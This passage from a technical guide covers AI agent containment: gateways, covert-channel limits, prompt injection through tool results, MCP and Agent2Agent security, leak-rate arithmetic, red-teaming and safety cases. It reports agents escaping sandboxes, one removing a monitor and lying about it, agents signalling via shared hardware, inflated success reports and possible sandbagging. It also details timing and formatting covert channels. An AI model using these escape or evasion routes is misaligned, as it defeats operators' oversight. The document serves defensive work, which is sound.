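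Keeping the credential in the gateway avoids this. The gateway adds the credential only to requests that pass the rules, and it must check that the reply doesn't repeat it. Cloudflare advises adding credentials only to encrypted requests. Its handler doesn't encrypt requests that the sandbox sent unencrypted, so a credential added to one would cross the internet in readable form.

A narrower design gives the agent one function, such as "submit this repair". The function runs outside the sandbox, uses the credential there and returns only the outcome. The agent can't choose the address or the type of request, so it has less to misuse. But somebody has to write and maintain a function for every kind of action the job needs.

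The gateway also has to verify who sent each request. Cloudflare notes that a sandbox's name determines which sandbox a request reaches but doesn't show who sent it. A service that relies on the name alone could give one customer's files to another. Cloudflare tells developers to check the sender's identity and use it to determine the sandbox name.

### One-way links and structured messages

Some channels need to carry data in only one direction. A data diode enforces this physically. The sending machine has a light source at its end of an optical fibre and the receiving machine has only a detector, so nothing can travel back.

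A diode that only lets data out works well for logs. The sandbox's host sends records through it, and an attacker who takes over the log collector can't use the link to send the agent instructions. The agent can still leak data by writing it into the logs. If the diode points inwards instead, staff can send packages in and the agent can't make requests that leak data, but the packages may still contain hostile code.

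The drawback is that the sender gets no confirmation that its data arrived. Ordinary network software waits for confirmations and stops sending without them, so a diode needs special software that sends everything with enough repetition to fill any gaps. If an operator added a small return signal just for confirmations to a diode pointing inwards, the agent's side could send data out by varying the confirmations' timing, as Lampson's service did by varying its load on the machine.

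When an agent has to report something, it can leak less information through a form with fixed options than through a paragraph of text. Suppose the coding agent reports a fault by choosing one of 4 severity levels, one of 200 files and one of 1,000 line numbers. It can send $4 \times 200 \times 1{,}000 = 800{,}000$ different reports, so each carries at most $\log_2 800{,}000 \approx 19.6$ bits. A 500-character comment, at eight bits per character, could carry 4,000 bits. A form also protects the recipient, because the agent can't use a line number to instruct another agent or persuade a reviewer to grant access.

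Adding a free-text box for "notes" removes most of this protection. The gateway should also extract the three values and write a new message from them. Otherwise the agent can signal through details that the form leaves open, such as spacing or field order. The order of three fields can carry $\log_2 6 \approx 2.6$ bits.

A form has no field for a kind of fault that its designer didn't think of, so if the agent finds one, the operator may never hear about it. One compromise is to require forms for everything sent to another machine and allow free text only in reports to a trained reviewer.

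### Instructions in incoming content

The gateway's outgoing rules don't protect the agent from what it reads. Pirch and colleagues describe how an OpenClaw-type assistant handles a message. The software puts the operator's instructions and the user's request in a list, which it passes to the language model. When the model calls a tool, such as a web search, the software runs it and adds the result to the same list. The model then processes the whole list to produce its next step.

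All four assistants examined put trusted and untrusted text in the same list. If a web page contains the sentence "email this folder to the following address", that sentence goes into the list alongside the user's own request, and only the model's judgement separates the two.

Verifying the sender doesn't help here, because the registry may deliver the package its publisher signed, with an instruction planted in the documentation. Filters help less than one might expect, because the assistants can install "skills", which are written directions for doing a task, sometimes with programs attached. A filter that removes instructions would be useless for skills, since they consist of instructions. According to Pirch and colleagues, the malware-scanning service VirusTotal documented hundreds of malicious skills in February 2026.

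A stronger check is to have a separate model, with no tools and no private data, read the page and fill in a form. If the coding agent needs the latest version number of a package, the form accepts only a version number. If the separate model is hijacked, it could enter the wrong number, but it couldn't pass the coding agent an instruction to email a folder.

That works only when the operator knows in advance what kind of fact the agent needs. An agent that has to learn an unfamiliar tool must read the tool's documentation in full. It is then better to assume that the text may take control of the agent, and to remove the agent's secrets and sensitive permissions before it starts reading.

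### Links between agents

Inside a single organisation, the operator can read both sides of the conversation. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 considers the case of a misaligned copy of Claude Opus 4.6 trying to spread its goals to other copies. Its channels, such as code changes and internal messages, carry plain text that automatic monitors or employees read. Anthropic expects somebody would notice in time, because most routes to catastrophe take at least a few days to become irreversible.

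The report also says that the automatic monitors don't cover every internal use and that Anthropic hasn't tested them end to end. Its argument is fairly convincing for a complicated plan that has to reach hundreds of copies, but weaker for a password, which one copy can pass to another in a single message.

Plain text can also carry hidden content. Bar Mazuz, an engineer who builds secure environments for agents, treats a message between agents as a possible instruction, compressed secret or coded signal, according to The Next Web's *Why the next AI safety problem is the conversation between models*. His virtual machines have one narrow exit, and another agent inspects every message that leaves.

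The article reports no tests of this design. The inspector is a language model reading text that may be hostile, so a message might hijack it. An operator who copies the idea should let the inspector block messages, but should not let it edit them, use tools or approve anything that the gateway's rules forbid. Then the worst a hijacked inspector can do is block useful messages or approve ones that the rules would have allowed anyway.

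Links between organisations are harder to secure. Suppose the coding agent asks a package maintainer's agent whether others have reported a certain fault. The operator can't test the other agent's model, read its logs or find out what it does with the question. Two open standards cover such links.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an AI application, the client, to servers that offer tools or data and may belong to someone else. Anthropic introduced it in 2024, and MCP's security rules arrived in stages. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) says developers now download its software kits more than 400 million times a month.

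The March 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol added an authorisation framework based on OAuth 2.1. Under OAuth, an authorisation server issues the client a token with limited permissions, so the client doesn't need the user's password. The same revision lets a server that provides tools label each one, for instance as read-only or destructive. An operator shouldn't rely on these labels unless it trusts the server, because the server's owner writes them.

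In June 2025, the Model Context Protocol (2025) began requiring clients to name the server they want a token for. This prevents a malicious server from getting a token that works elsewhere. In the coding agent's case, a token for the maintainer's server would not work at the results repository.

The current revision of the Model Context Protocol (2026), dated 28 July, now requires clients to store credentials under the authorisation server that issued them and never to use them with a different one. If the server changes, the client must register again. This closes a gap that could let a client present one organisation's credentials to another.

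That revision also removed sessions. Every request now carries its protocol version and a list of what the client can do, according to the changelog of the Model Context Protocol (2026). This makes inspection easier, because a gateway can examine a request without remembering earlier ones. Model Context Protocol's *2026-07-28 Release Candidate* (2026) says that deployments that used to need deep packet inspection, in which a gateway reads the contents of the traffic, can now route requests by a header that names the method. The header is enough for routing, but for containment the operator still has to read the contents, because a permitted method can carry a stolen file.

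The revision also lets a server return any JSON value (JSON is a common format for structured data) as structured content. Structured content is therefore no longer necessarily narrow, and an operator who relies on forms has to define the permitted fields. Under the revision, clients "should" identify themselves on each request, but this is a recommendation, and a name that a client gives itself does not verify its identity.

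The Model Context Protocol (MCP) also has a problem that tokens alone can't solve. Its *Security Best Practices* begins its list of attacks with the confused deputy, a program with legitimate permissions that someone else tricks into using them on their behalf. In such an attack, the tokens can all be valid even though the reason for the request is wrong, so a channel needs a stated purpose as well as a verified identity.

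Agent2Agent, which Google introduced in April 2025 and later gave to the Linux Foundation, connects agents directly. Each agent publishes a card that lists its skills, its address and the kinds of login it accepts. Another agent calling it logs in by an ordinary web method, such as OAuth, over an encrypted connection. Version 0.3, from July 2025, lets the publisher sign the card so that callers can detect a forgery. Agents can work together without revealing their memory or tools, which protects each company's secrets but prevents either operator from inspecting the other's agent.

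Both standards therefore leave much of the list to the operators. Each operator needs its own gateway to enforce the channel's purpose, read the messages, cap their size and keep a log. The coding agent could send the maintainer's agent a form with the package, the version and an error code, and receive "known" or "unknown" with the number of a corrected version. The coding agent's token should expire when the job ends, and should not work for any third agent that the maintainer's agent passes the question to. If both operators keep logs, they can compare them when they disagree about what their agents sent.

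Even a perfect login identifies only an organisation's server, so it can't show which model is running there. In the October 2026 update to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic describes a prototype that checks whether an output came from a particular set of model weights. While building it, the company began to sign all its internal token traffic, the small units of text that its models read and write. The signatures have already caught one rare, harmless error. Anthropic uses this within its own systems, but a similar check between companies could show an operator that the agent at the other end is still the model it agreed to deal with, though not that the model is telling the truth.

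### How much can leak

Inspection will miss some leaks, so the operator needs a limit on how much can get out unnoticed. If a channel carries at most $C$ bits per second, the number of bits that leak in $t$ seconds is

$$B \le C \times t,$$

however cleverly the agent encodes them. A terabyte of model weights is $8 \times 10^{12}$ bits. At 1 megabit per second, sending it takes 8 million seconds, or about 93 days. A 256-bit encryption key takes about four minutes even at 1 bit per second.

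| What leaks | At 1 gigabit per second | At 1 megabit per second | At 1 bit per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights, 1 terabyte | 2.2 hours | 93 days | About 250,000 years |
| Customer database, 1 gigabyte | 8 seconds | 2.2 hours | About 250 years |
| A page of text, 3,000 characters | Under a millisecond | 24 milliseconds | 6.7 hours |
| A 256-bit key | Under a millisecond | Under a millisecond | About 4 minutes |

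A cap therefore protects large files but does very little to protect small secrets. How well it protects large files also depends on how quickly staff notice a leak. If they would take 30 days to detect a slow, steady leak, the cap has to be below about 3.1 megabits per second to keep a terabyte from getting out in that time.

The thief may not need the whole terabyte, because engineers often shrink a model by storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16, with some loss of quality. At 1 megabit per second, the thief could send out the smaller copy in 23 days, so preventing this for 30 days would require a cap below about 0.77 megabits per second. The cap must also apply to the agents' combined traffic, because a thousand agents sending 1 megabit per second each could send the full terabyte in a little over two hours.

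Anthropic has placed such limits on the computing environments that hold its model weights. *Activating ASL-3 Protections*, from May 2025, calls them "preliminary egress bandwidth controls". ASL-3 is a set of safeguards for the company's more capable models. Security systems can block traffic that looks unusual. The limits are meant to be so low that a thief who had broken through most other defences would still have great difficulty getting the weights out before somebody noticed.

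The announcement gives no rate, so an outsider can't do the calculation above for Anthropic's systems. Anthropic also said it expected to reach sufficiently low limits "over time", which implies that it hadn't reached them yet. In the longer accompanying report, Anthropic says that imposing limits forced it to find out how data was leaving its systems, and that this improved its ability to detect and respond to problems. That benefit doesn't depend on how low the limit is, because an operator must account for all outgoing traffic before capping it.

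The report on ASL-3 was mainly about human thieves. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic considered a model that copies its own weights to an outside server. It rated its monitoring and the model's apparent lack of inclination to escape as moderate reasons for confidence, and the security measures specific to the weights as a weak one. The published evidence supports egress limits as a useful extra barrier against weight theft, but Anthropic doesn't rely heavily on weight security against its own models.

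Anthropic described the limits as a step towards air-gapping the weights, if that became necessary. In May 2026, according to updates in its roadmap, the company doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. But by October it had built prototype environments to measure how much isolation would reduce productivity, and it planned to run some finished models in isolated environments soon.

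The operator has to protect small secrets with something other than a cap. If each package request carries ten bits, as in the earlier example, 26 requests can convey a 256-bit key. If the agent can also choose which second of a minute to send each request in, each request carries another $\log_2 60 \approx 5.9$ bits, and 17 are enough. A cap low enough to prevent this would stop the agent from getting its packages.

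Lampson's masking works if the operator fixes the order and timing of the requests as well as the list of packages. The operator can also keep the key out of the sandbox, or replace it after each job so that a leaked copy is useless. Replacing keys on a schedule is a weak defence against a fast leak. Even at 1 bit per second, an agent could send out fourteen 256-bit keys in an hour.

### Oracles that give limited answers

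The strictest policy that *The AGI Containment Problem* considers is to ask the system a small number of multiple-choice questions and let nothing else out. If people write 20 questions with four options each, every answer carries $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits, and the session releases at most 40 bits. That is enough to distinguish about 1.1 trillion sets of answers, but it amounts to only five characters of ordinary text, which is too little for an argument or a working program.

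The 40-bit limit holds only if nothing but the answers gets out. If the system can also decline to answer, it has five options per question, and the total rises to about 46 bits. If the people asking can see in which second of a minute each answer arrives, the delays can carry another 118 bits, nearly three times as much as the answers. The gateway should release all the answers together at a fixed time and replace any missing answer with one that the operator chose beforehand.

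Seven sessions of 40 bits are enough to transmit a 256-bit key, so the operator also needs to limit the total number of bits across the whole project. Resetting the system between sessions makes it harder to continue a message from one to the next, though identical copies might still work out the same plan independently. Babcock and colleagues also propose shuffling the answers before anyone sees them, so that the system can't use their order to send a message.

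A limit on bits doesn't limit the harm one answer can do. If an engineer asks which of four repairs to install, the answer carries only 2 bits, but a wrong answer could still put a dangerous flaw into a bank's software. The design protects against persuasion and hidden messages. To protect against bad answers, people must be able to check each answer or tolerate the harm if it is wrong.

Within those limits an oracle can be useful for searching. Suppose a program with a million lines contains one fault. The operator asks which quarter of the program contains it, then divides that quarter into four and asks again, until one line is left. Ten questions are enough, because $4^{10}$ is slightly more than a million. The answers release 20 bits in total, and a programmer can read the line to check whether the oracle was right. Chemists could use the same method to choose which of their own candidate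 compounds to test next, since the laboratory test would expose a bad choice.

Limited answers also suit early tests of a new model. A multiple-choice exam can show whether the model knows a dangerous subject without letting it explain the subject, although the model could deliberately answer wrongly to appear harmless.

The design is almost useless for the coding agent's job. A repair of 2,000 characters contains up to 16,000 bits, which would take 8,000 questions. People would have to write all the options, so they would need to think of the solution before the system could choose it. Babcock and colleagues expected any developer working under such heavy restrictions to fall behind its competitors. An operator is therefore more likely to use them when asking a few important questions of a system that nobody is yet willing to connect to anything else.

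## Testing containment before relying on it

One forgotten setting can make a sandbox differ from its design, so the operator has to test it before putting a capable agent inside. Six tests cover most of what can go wrong. The cheap ones come first, so that the operator doesn't pay expert attackers to find simple mistakes such as a connection left open.

1. Try the forbidden destinations from inside the sandbox.
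2. Compare the running configuration with the intended one.
3. Plant decoy credentials that raise an alarm when anyone uses them.
4. Set off the alarms and automatic stops on purpose, and follow them to the end.
5. Have skilled people and capable models attack the boundary.
6. Ask outsiders to review it.

### Checking from inside

The operator starts a sandbox exactly as it would for a real job, but runs a short script in place of the agent. For the coding agent, the script would try to open an ordinary website, upload to the package store, and connect to the payroll database and a neighbouring agent's sandbox. These attempts should all fail. The script should also make the permitted requests, and those should succeed, because a sandbox with a completely broken network would pass the rest of the test.

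A request can reach its destination even if the reply never comes back, and from inside the sandbox this looks the same as a blocked request. So the script should also try to contact an outside machine that the operator controls, and the operator should check whether anything arrived.

Testing whether an environment is offline by sending a request from inside it takes minutes. In July 2026 OpenAI learned that a partner had mistakenly connected a test environment to the internet after telling the models inside that they were offline. One such request would have revealed the mistake.

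A script tries only the destinations its author thought of. To find the others, the operator reads the settings that are actually in force on the machines and compares them with the approved list:

```
                      intended             running
package store         12 packages, read    12 packages, read
results repository    1 repair, 50 KB      1 repair, 50 KB
old-mirror.example    (not listed)         read and write
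```

The third line is the forgotten allowlist entry from an earlier job. Reading the configuration file might not reveal it, because somebody may have changed the machine by hand or an update may have failed halfway. The comparison should run automatically before every job, and any difference should stop the job from starting.

The escape at OpenAI on 20 September depended on a difference between the intended and actual configurations. An internal service passed some requests to the outside when it shouldn't have, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026). OpenAI then restricted what the service would accept and added blocks in two independent layers. But comparing the configurations can only confirm that the operator built what it meant to build. The July escape went through a package service that the agents were supposed to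 reach, so this comparison would have found nothing wrong.

### Decoys, alarms and automatic stops

A decoy credential is a password or key that opens nothing. The operator leaves it where a snooping agent would find it, such as in a file called "payroll access", and sets a server outside the sandbox to raise an alarm whenever anyone tries it. False alarms are rare because nobody has a legitimate reason to use the decoy. The design firm ZURB recommends synthetic credentials labelled with the run they belong to, so that staff can tell at once which agent used one.

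An unused decoy is weak evidence of good behaviour, because the agent may not have looked in the folder containing it, or may have recognised it as a decoy. A model that meets the same decoy in thousands of training runs might learn to avoid it, so the operator should vary where decoys are and what they look like.

Staff should then use a decoy themselves and time the response. A full test covers the alarm, the person who reads it, the order to stop and the shutdown of every process the agent started. Testing each part separately isn't enough, as the September escape showed. OpenAI's monitoring flagged the agent within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. But the run didn't stop automatically as planned, Diario TI reports, and staff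 ended it by hand about two and a half hours later. That agent had only limited access to the internet. Over a channel of 1 megabit per second, an agent could send about 110 megabytes in 15 minutes, and the whole 1-gigabyte customer database from the earlier table in two and a half hours.

OpenAI also replayed the recorded activity of the Hugging Face incident through its expanded monitoring. In the replay, Business Today reports, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. Replaying a real attack is a good test of detection, and every operator who has had an incident can do it with little effort. It reveals little about the response, however, because a recording can't show whether staff would have stopped the agents in those 30 hours. OpenAI also expanded the system after the incident,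 so the replay was an easier test than an unfamiliar attack would be.

If a person has to approve an agent's commands, the operator should test that person too, by slipping in some dangerous ones. ZURB reports that in tests of Anthropic's Claude Code, a separate model that reviews commands caught 89% of the dangerous ones, while manual approval alone caught 14%.

### Keeping monitors out of reach

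Containment tests rely on monitors. If an agent can edit the log, the operator can't tell whether a clean log means that nothing happened or that the agent deleted the evidence. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI goes offline; agents still talk via CPU cache* reports that a GPT-6 Astra agent removed a safety monitor and then lied about it during internal coding work that OpenAI disclosed in October 2026. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and their risks, argued the same month that developers should treat the tools they use to observe agents as security-critical infrastructure.

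A company that uses agents to write its software must store the log outside the sandbox and also keep the agents from changing the monitor's source code, or at least require a person to approve each change. The log can go into write-once storage, which accepts new records but doesn't let anyone alter old ones. OpenAI recommends this, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, partly because it also prevents staff from editing the log by accident. The monitor should send a signal at fixed intervals, so that an alarm goes off if it stops working.

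Training can weaken a monitor even when the model can't tamper with it. Some monitors read a model's chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning it writes before it acts. If the automatic grader that scores the model's work also penalizes bad intentions in this reasoning, the model could raise its score either by behaving better or by no longer writing its intentions down. OpenAI therefore advises keeping the reasoning hidden from graders.

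The operator tests the containment by giving a test agent the same permissions as the real one and telling it to disable, flood or mislead the monitors.

### OpenAI's red-teaming campaign

Red-teaming means attacking a system with its owner's permission, to find weaknesses before a real attacker does. OpenAI red-teamed its own containment in autumn 2026, during the pause in training that followed the September escape. It formed teams of agents from the models that were best at hacking and had them attack isolated copies of its research infrastructure. The agents received source code and configuration details, as Diario TI describes, and had three kinds of goal: to reach an outside server, cross internal security boundaries, and pass information between environments that should have been separate. The campaign used hundreds of billions of tokens.

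Giving the agents the source code made the test harsher than most real runs, where an agent has to work out how its environment is built. The harsher test is sensible because an agent that works for days may learn a good deal about its environment anyway.

The agents found flaws in nearly every part of the boundary:

| Where the flaws were | Assumption that broke | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
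| Widely used outside software | Popular components are sound | Reported the flaws and contributed fixes |
| Virtual machines | An agent can't get from its virtual machine to the host | Reported and fixed flaws in several products |
| Internal services with limited internet access | Each service can be used only for its purpose | Installed patches, tightened network restrictions and told the vendors |

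They also found that agents on separate virtual machines could communicate through the hardware they shared. Engadget reports that, in response, OpenAI added monitoring checks for models trying to collaborate. These checks detect the communication but don't close the channel.

One of the flaws was in Brotli, a data compression tool that much web software relies on. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that Brotli's developers had removed the error from the source code in February, before anyone knew it was dangerous, but hadn't released a new version. The corrected versions came out on 21 October. Until then, even operators running the latest release were exposed, so keeping software up to date doesn't replace testing it by attacking it.

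ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) reproduces a statement in which OpenAI's main conclusion is that the agents found no route to the internet that they could "easily exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors". This does not rule out routes that were difficult to exploit or visible to the monitors. According to Diario TI, the agents did reach the internet through internal services. The conclusion therefore depends on the monitors detecting such activity and on somebody stopping the run in time, and the automatic stop had failed in September. OpenAI says it reviewed its stopping mechanisms before it resumed training on 1 October.

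OpenAI's stated aim is more demanding than its conclusion. The Vanguard USA quotes the company as saying that it must always be able to prevent "unauthorized, arbitrary access to the live internet". The campaign is evidence of progress towards that aim but doesn't show that OpenAI has achieved it.

The agents found fewer flaws as the campaign went on. This is encouraging, since repairs should have that effect, but it would also happen if the agents had found every flaw they were capable of finding. OpenAI expects future models to discover flaws that nobody knows about today. It has reserved computing power for continuous red-teaming, and said in November that its strongest models were still attacking the system.

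### Checking the attackers' reports

An operator who uses agents as attackers can't rely on their reports alone. In a separate project, OpenAI had agents search the Linux kernel for flaws that let an ordinary user take full control of a machine. In an early run, the agents claimed 200 successes, but 20 of those successes used a different flaw from the one assigned, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026). OpenAI tightened the rules and added an independent check.

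In a containment test, the operator can verify an escape by putting a random number inside the sandbox and a server outside, and counting an escape only when the number arrives at the server. But there is no similar check on an agent that reports finding no way out. It may have missed one, or, if it is badly misaligned, it may have found one and not reported it. Using several different models as attackers reduces both risks.

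People are still useful as attackers because they can try things that an agent in a copied environment can't, such as persuading a staff member to grant access. They can also notice how small flaws can be combined. In September 2025, OpenAI described how government testers had found flaws in one of its products that seemed harmless at first but were serious in combination. Whoever ranks the results should therefore consider what each flaw would allow an attacker who can also exploit the others.

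### Outside review

A company's own testers tend to share its assumptions, and their employer has an interest in a good result. The AI safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research each sent a researcher into OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026, and published a summary on 22 October. The researchers had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. They found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to take hundreds of actions without being monitored, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

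This review covered monitoring as it stood on 21 July. It doesn't cover the containment that OpenAI built in the autumn. The two announcements came a day apart and are easy to confuse. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had since repaired the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they haven't verified the repairs. Outsiders can check some individual fixes from the autumn work in public vulnerability records, but nobody has published a full independent audit of that work.

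Earlier in the year, METR had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities there too. Two reviews are a small sample, but both suggest that a developer should expect outsiders to find something its own staff missed. A review is useful to others only if the reviewers state which version they examined and when, and if somebody tests the repairs.

### What a clean record is worth

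Suppose the coding agent's operator finishes these tests, then runs the agent 300 times on ordinary jobs and sees no breach. The formula used earlier for rare breaches, applied to 300 independent runs, gives a 95% upper bound on the chance $p$ of a breach in each run:

$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05 \;\Rightarrow\; p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099.$$

With 95% confidence, the test rules out breach rates above about 1% per run. A rate of 1% would still produce about 100 breaches in 10,000 runs.

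The true rate may be much lower, but the test can't show it. It also often misses rates that would matter a great deal in practice:

| True breach rate per run | Breaches expected in 10,000 runs | Chance that 300 test runs show none |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 5% |
| 0.5% | 50 | 22% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 74% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 97% |

A sandbox that leaks in 0.1% of runs passes the test about three times out of four. Lowering the upper bound on the leak rate to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean runs.

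Two common habits make the real bound on the breach rate worse than the calculated one. Operators often repeat nearly the same run many times. If the 300 runs consist of 30 groups of ten, and the runs in each group always have the same outcome, they count as only 30 runs, and the bound rises from 1% to about 9.5%. Operators also often test again after a failure. If the breach rate is 1% and the repairs don't lower it, the chance of passing the 300-run test at least once in ten attempts is about 40%. The operator should record every test, including the failed ones, and confirm that each repair removed the cause of the breach.

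### Why the bound expires

The bound applies only to the model, environment and kind of job tested. The breach rate is how often the agent tries to get out multiplied by how often an attempt succeeds, and both can change with the model. For example, a hypothetical model that tries in 2% of runs and succeeds in 10% of its attempts has a breach rate of 0.2% and a 55% chance of passing the 300-run test. If its successor tries in 10% of runs and succeeds in half of its attempts, the breach rate rises to 5%. The old test result no longer applies, even though the sandbox hasn't changed.

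The Linux project shows how quickly the second factor can rise. Help Net Security reports that in mid-October 2026 OpenAI ran an unreleased model against the latest version of the kernel, and the model produced working attacks on 948 distinct flaws at a cost of $1,279 each. In a sample of 166 attacks, the researchers counted ten techniques that were new to them and to the outside experts they consulted. The flaws were already in the code when operators were testing their sandboxes with weaker models. The attacks start from an ordinary user's account, so they don't automatically defeat every sandbox, but an operator whose boundary relies on the host's kernel should test it again.

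A changed environment also invalidates the test result. A new log viewer, a renewed credential or an extra entry on the allowlist can create a path that didn't exist during the test. A change in the agent's work can invalidate the result too, because an agent that moves from repairing programs to booking travel has different reasons to look for a way out. Even a security patch changes the environment, but the operator should still install it rather than leave a known flaw open to keep a test result valid. The operator should then immediately repeat the tests that take little effort.

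Red-team results stay valid a little longer when the attackers are stronger than the agent in the sandbox. If a capable model with the sandbox's source code can't get out, a weaker model without it probably can't either. This is a reason to test with the best model available, but the attackers' advantage disappears when the next model arrives.

### Putting the results into a safety case

A **safety case** brings this evidence together in one argument. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases for AI as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and traces them to safety-critical industries. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed applying the idea to training, before deployment. The company now believes developers should have to produce structured safety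 documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the training stage in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success.

OpenAI's guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and the investigation of incidents. The Indian Express reports that they call for repeated red-teaming of the sandboxes, the infrastructure around them and every service the model could touch, including the stored copy of the web. They also call for an alert that reaches a person on duty and automatically pauses the run. Developers are asked to track whether a model recognises that it is being tested, and to set a level at which this blocks further progress. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, passing the tests in this section does not show how it will behave otherwise.

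For the coding agent, a short safety case built from the tests above could look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | In the next 10,000 jobs, fewer than 1 in 1,000 will reach an unlisted destination, and staff or automatic systems will stop at least 95% of those within 15 minutes |
| Assumptions | The model, the sandbox and the type of job stay as they were in the tests; the package store and the fetcher share no weakness; the agent can't alter the log and doesn't behave differently when tested |
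| Evidence | 3,000 independent runs without a breach; a configuration check before every job; a failed attack by a more capable model; 59 timed alarm tests, all successful |
| What would void it | A new model or further training; an unapproved change to the settings; use of a decoy; a failed alarm test; a newly discovered flaw in a component of the boundary |

The number of alarm tests comes from the same formula as before. After 59 successes in a row, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is just under 5%. After five successes it would be 45%, and the 15-minute promise would have almost no support, however many clean runs the operator could show. Under the weakest-link rule of Singh and colleagues, the whole claim could then be no stronger than the evidence from the alarm tests. They also point out that a missing record can undermine good data. Here, 3,000 clean runs would be weak evidence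 if nobody had recorded which version of the model was used.

Operators are most likely to neglect the last row, because evidence can go out of date without anyone noticing. This problem is worse during training, because the model changes constantly, whereas the coding agent's safety case assumes a model that stays the same. OpenAI's answer is to red-team with checkpoints, which are saved copies of the model from the run in progress. A checkpoint is always slightly older than the model being trained, so the developer needs some margin and has to repeat the attack often enough that the model doesn't improve beyond that margin between tests.

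OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that making them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of ability brings unforeseen complexity. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of models by staff or customers. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the newsletter writer Zvi wasn't sure the guidelines would be enough, but thought that fully implementing them would put developers "miles ahead of where we are today".

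Someone also has to decide whether a safety case is good enough. OpenAI says it may refer decisions about whether its protections are sufficient to its Safety Advisory Group, with oversight from a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Both belong to the organisation that wants the training to continue. An operator in the same position can at least ask someone who had no part in building the sandbox to look for the assumption in the safety case that is most likely to be false.

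## Suspending a channel and deciding when to reopen it

If an alarm test fails or an agent uses a decoy, the safety case no longer gives the operator good grounds for trusting the channel, and the operator should close it. A **suspension** is a temporary closure with stated **reopening conditions**, the evidence the operator requires before the channel may carry traffic again. The operator should write these conditions before anything goes wrong, because the people who write them afterwards are often held up by the closure and have a reason to make them lenient.

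### From open to open again

A suspension takes a channel through five states: open, suspended, under examination, open with restrictions, and open. No traffic crosses the channel while it is suspended or under examination. For the coding agent, the rules for each move could look like this:

| Move | Trigger | Who may order it | Work in progress | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open to suspended | An alarm, silence from a monitor, a failed identity check, or a change that voids the safety case | Any monitor or any member of staff, without approval | The gateway refuses new requests and cuts off transfers, and the agent's run freezes | The trigger, the time and the last requests that passed |
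| Suspended to under examination | Somebody on duty takes charge, within minutes | The person on duty | Staff save the frozen run and cancel its credentials | Who took charge, with copies of the logs, the sandbox and the model |
| Under examination to open | Proof that the alarm was false | Two people, one from outside the agent's team | The run continues with new credentials | The proof, and what set off the alarm |
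| Under examination to open with restrictions | Evidence that meets the reopening conditions | A senior person with no stake in the job | Jobs start again in clean sandboxes | The evidence, the risk that remains and the date of the next review |
| Open with restrictions to open | A set number of clean runs over a set time | The same senior person | Jobs carry on | The results, including false alarms |

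Any alarm during restricted use suspends the channel again. An examination can also end with a decision never to reopen it.

Anyone can close the channel, but only a few people can open it, because wrongly closing it is usually easier to repair than wrongly opening it. Carlucci and colleagues found the opposite arrangement in developers' public documents.

Suspending a channel takes the most planning when the agent is partway through a task. If the gateway cuts off a half-uploaded repair, the coding agent's operator loses at most an hour's work. But if the channel closes after a travel agency's model has paid for a flight and before it has reserved the hotel, the customer has only part of the trip booked. The operator can divide such jobs into steps that either finish or have no effect, and name a person to complete or reverse any job the agent left unfinished.

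An operator who suspends a channel should normally pause the agent's run too. In the NanoGPT case, and again in September, a model that found one route closed looked for another. A suspension gives a persistent agent the same reason to search. If the job can continue without the channel, the operator can let it run, but should tell the agent plainly that the channel is closed and watch the other routes more closely.

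### Links that stay up

Logging and shutdown links have to keep working while a channel is suspended. If the gateway closes the log's connection along with the others, staff can't see what the agent is doing when they most need to. If the stop order has to travel over the suspended channel, nobody can end the run. The log should therefore have its own link, preferably one-way, and the stop order should have another.

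A contained system could also get out through these links, as OpenAI learned when its test agents got online through similar ones. The links should therefore end inside the operator's own network.

Staff also need a way to reach one another that doesn't depend on whatever they are shutting down. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) advises operators of essential services such as power and water to test whether employees can communicate by backup methods during an outage, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Preps CI Fortify Recovery Guidance, Urges Testing*. An AI developer whose staff answer alarms on a chat service should run the same test.

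The gateway should close the channel when a monitor stops reporting. The monitor may have crashed, the network may have a fault, or the agent may have disabled the monitor, and the gateway can't distinguish these cases. Leaving the channel open until the cause is found would give the most time to an agent that has successfully hidden what it did.

The rule needs some tolerance, however. Suppose the monitor sends a signal every 10 seconds, or 8,640 times a day, and 1% of the signals get lost for harmless reasons. A gateway that closes after one missing signal will close wrongly about 86 times a day. If it waits for three missing signals in a row, and the losses are independent, the expected number of wrong closures falls to

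$$8{,}640 \times 0.01^3 \approx 0.009 \text{ a day},$$

or about one in four months. An agent that disables the monitor then gains at most half a minute.

The gateway should also close a channel that fails an identity check. Most failures will have an ordinary cause, such as an expired certificate, but someone impersonating the package registry would produce the same error. Other channels can stay open, so the coding agent can keep submitting repairs if the results repository still proves its identity.

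### What a wrong closure costs

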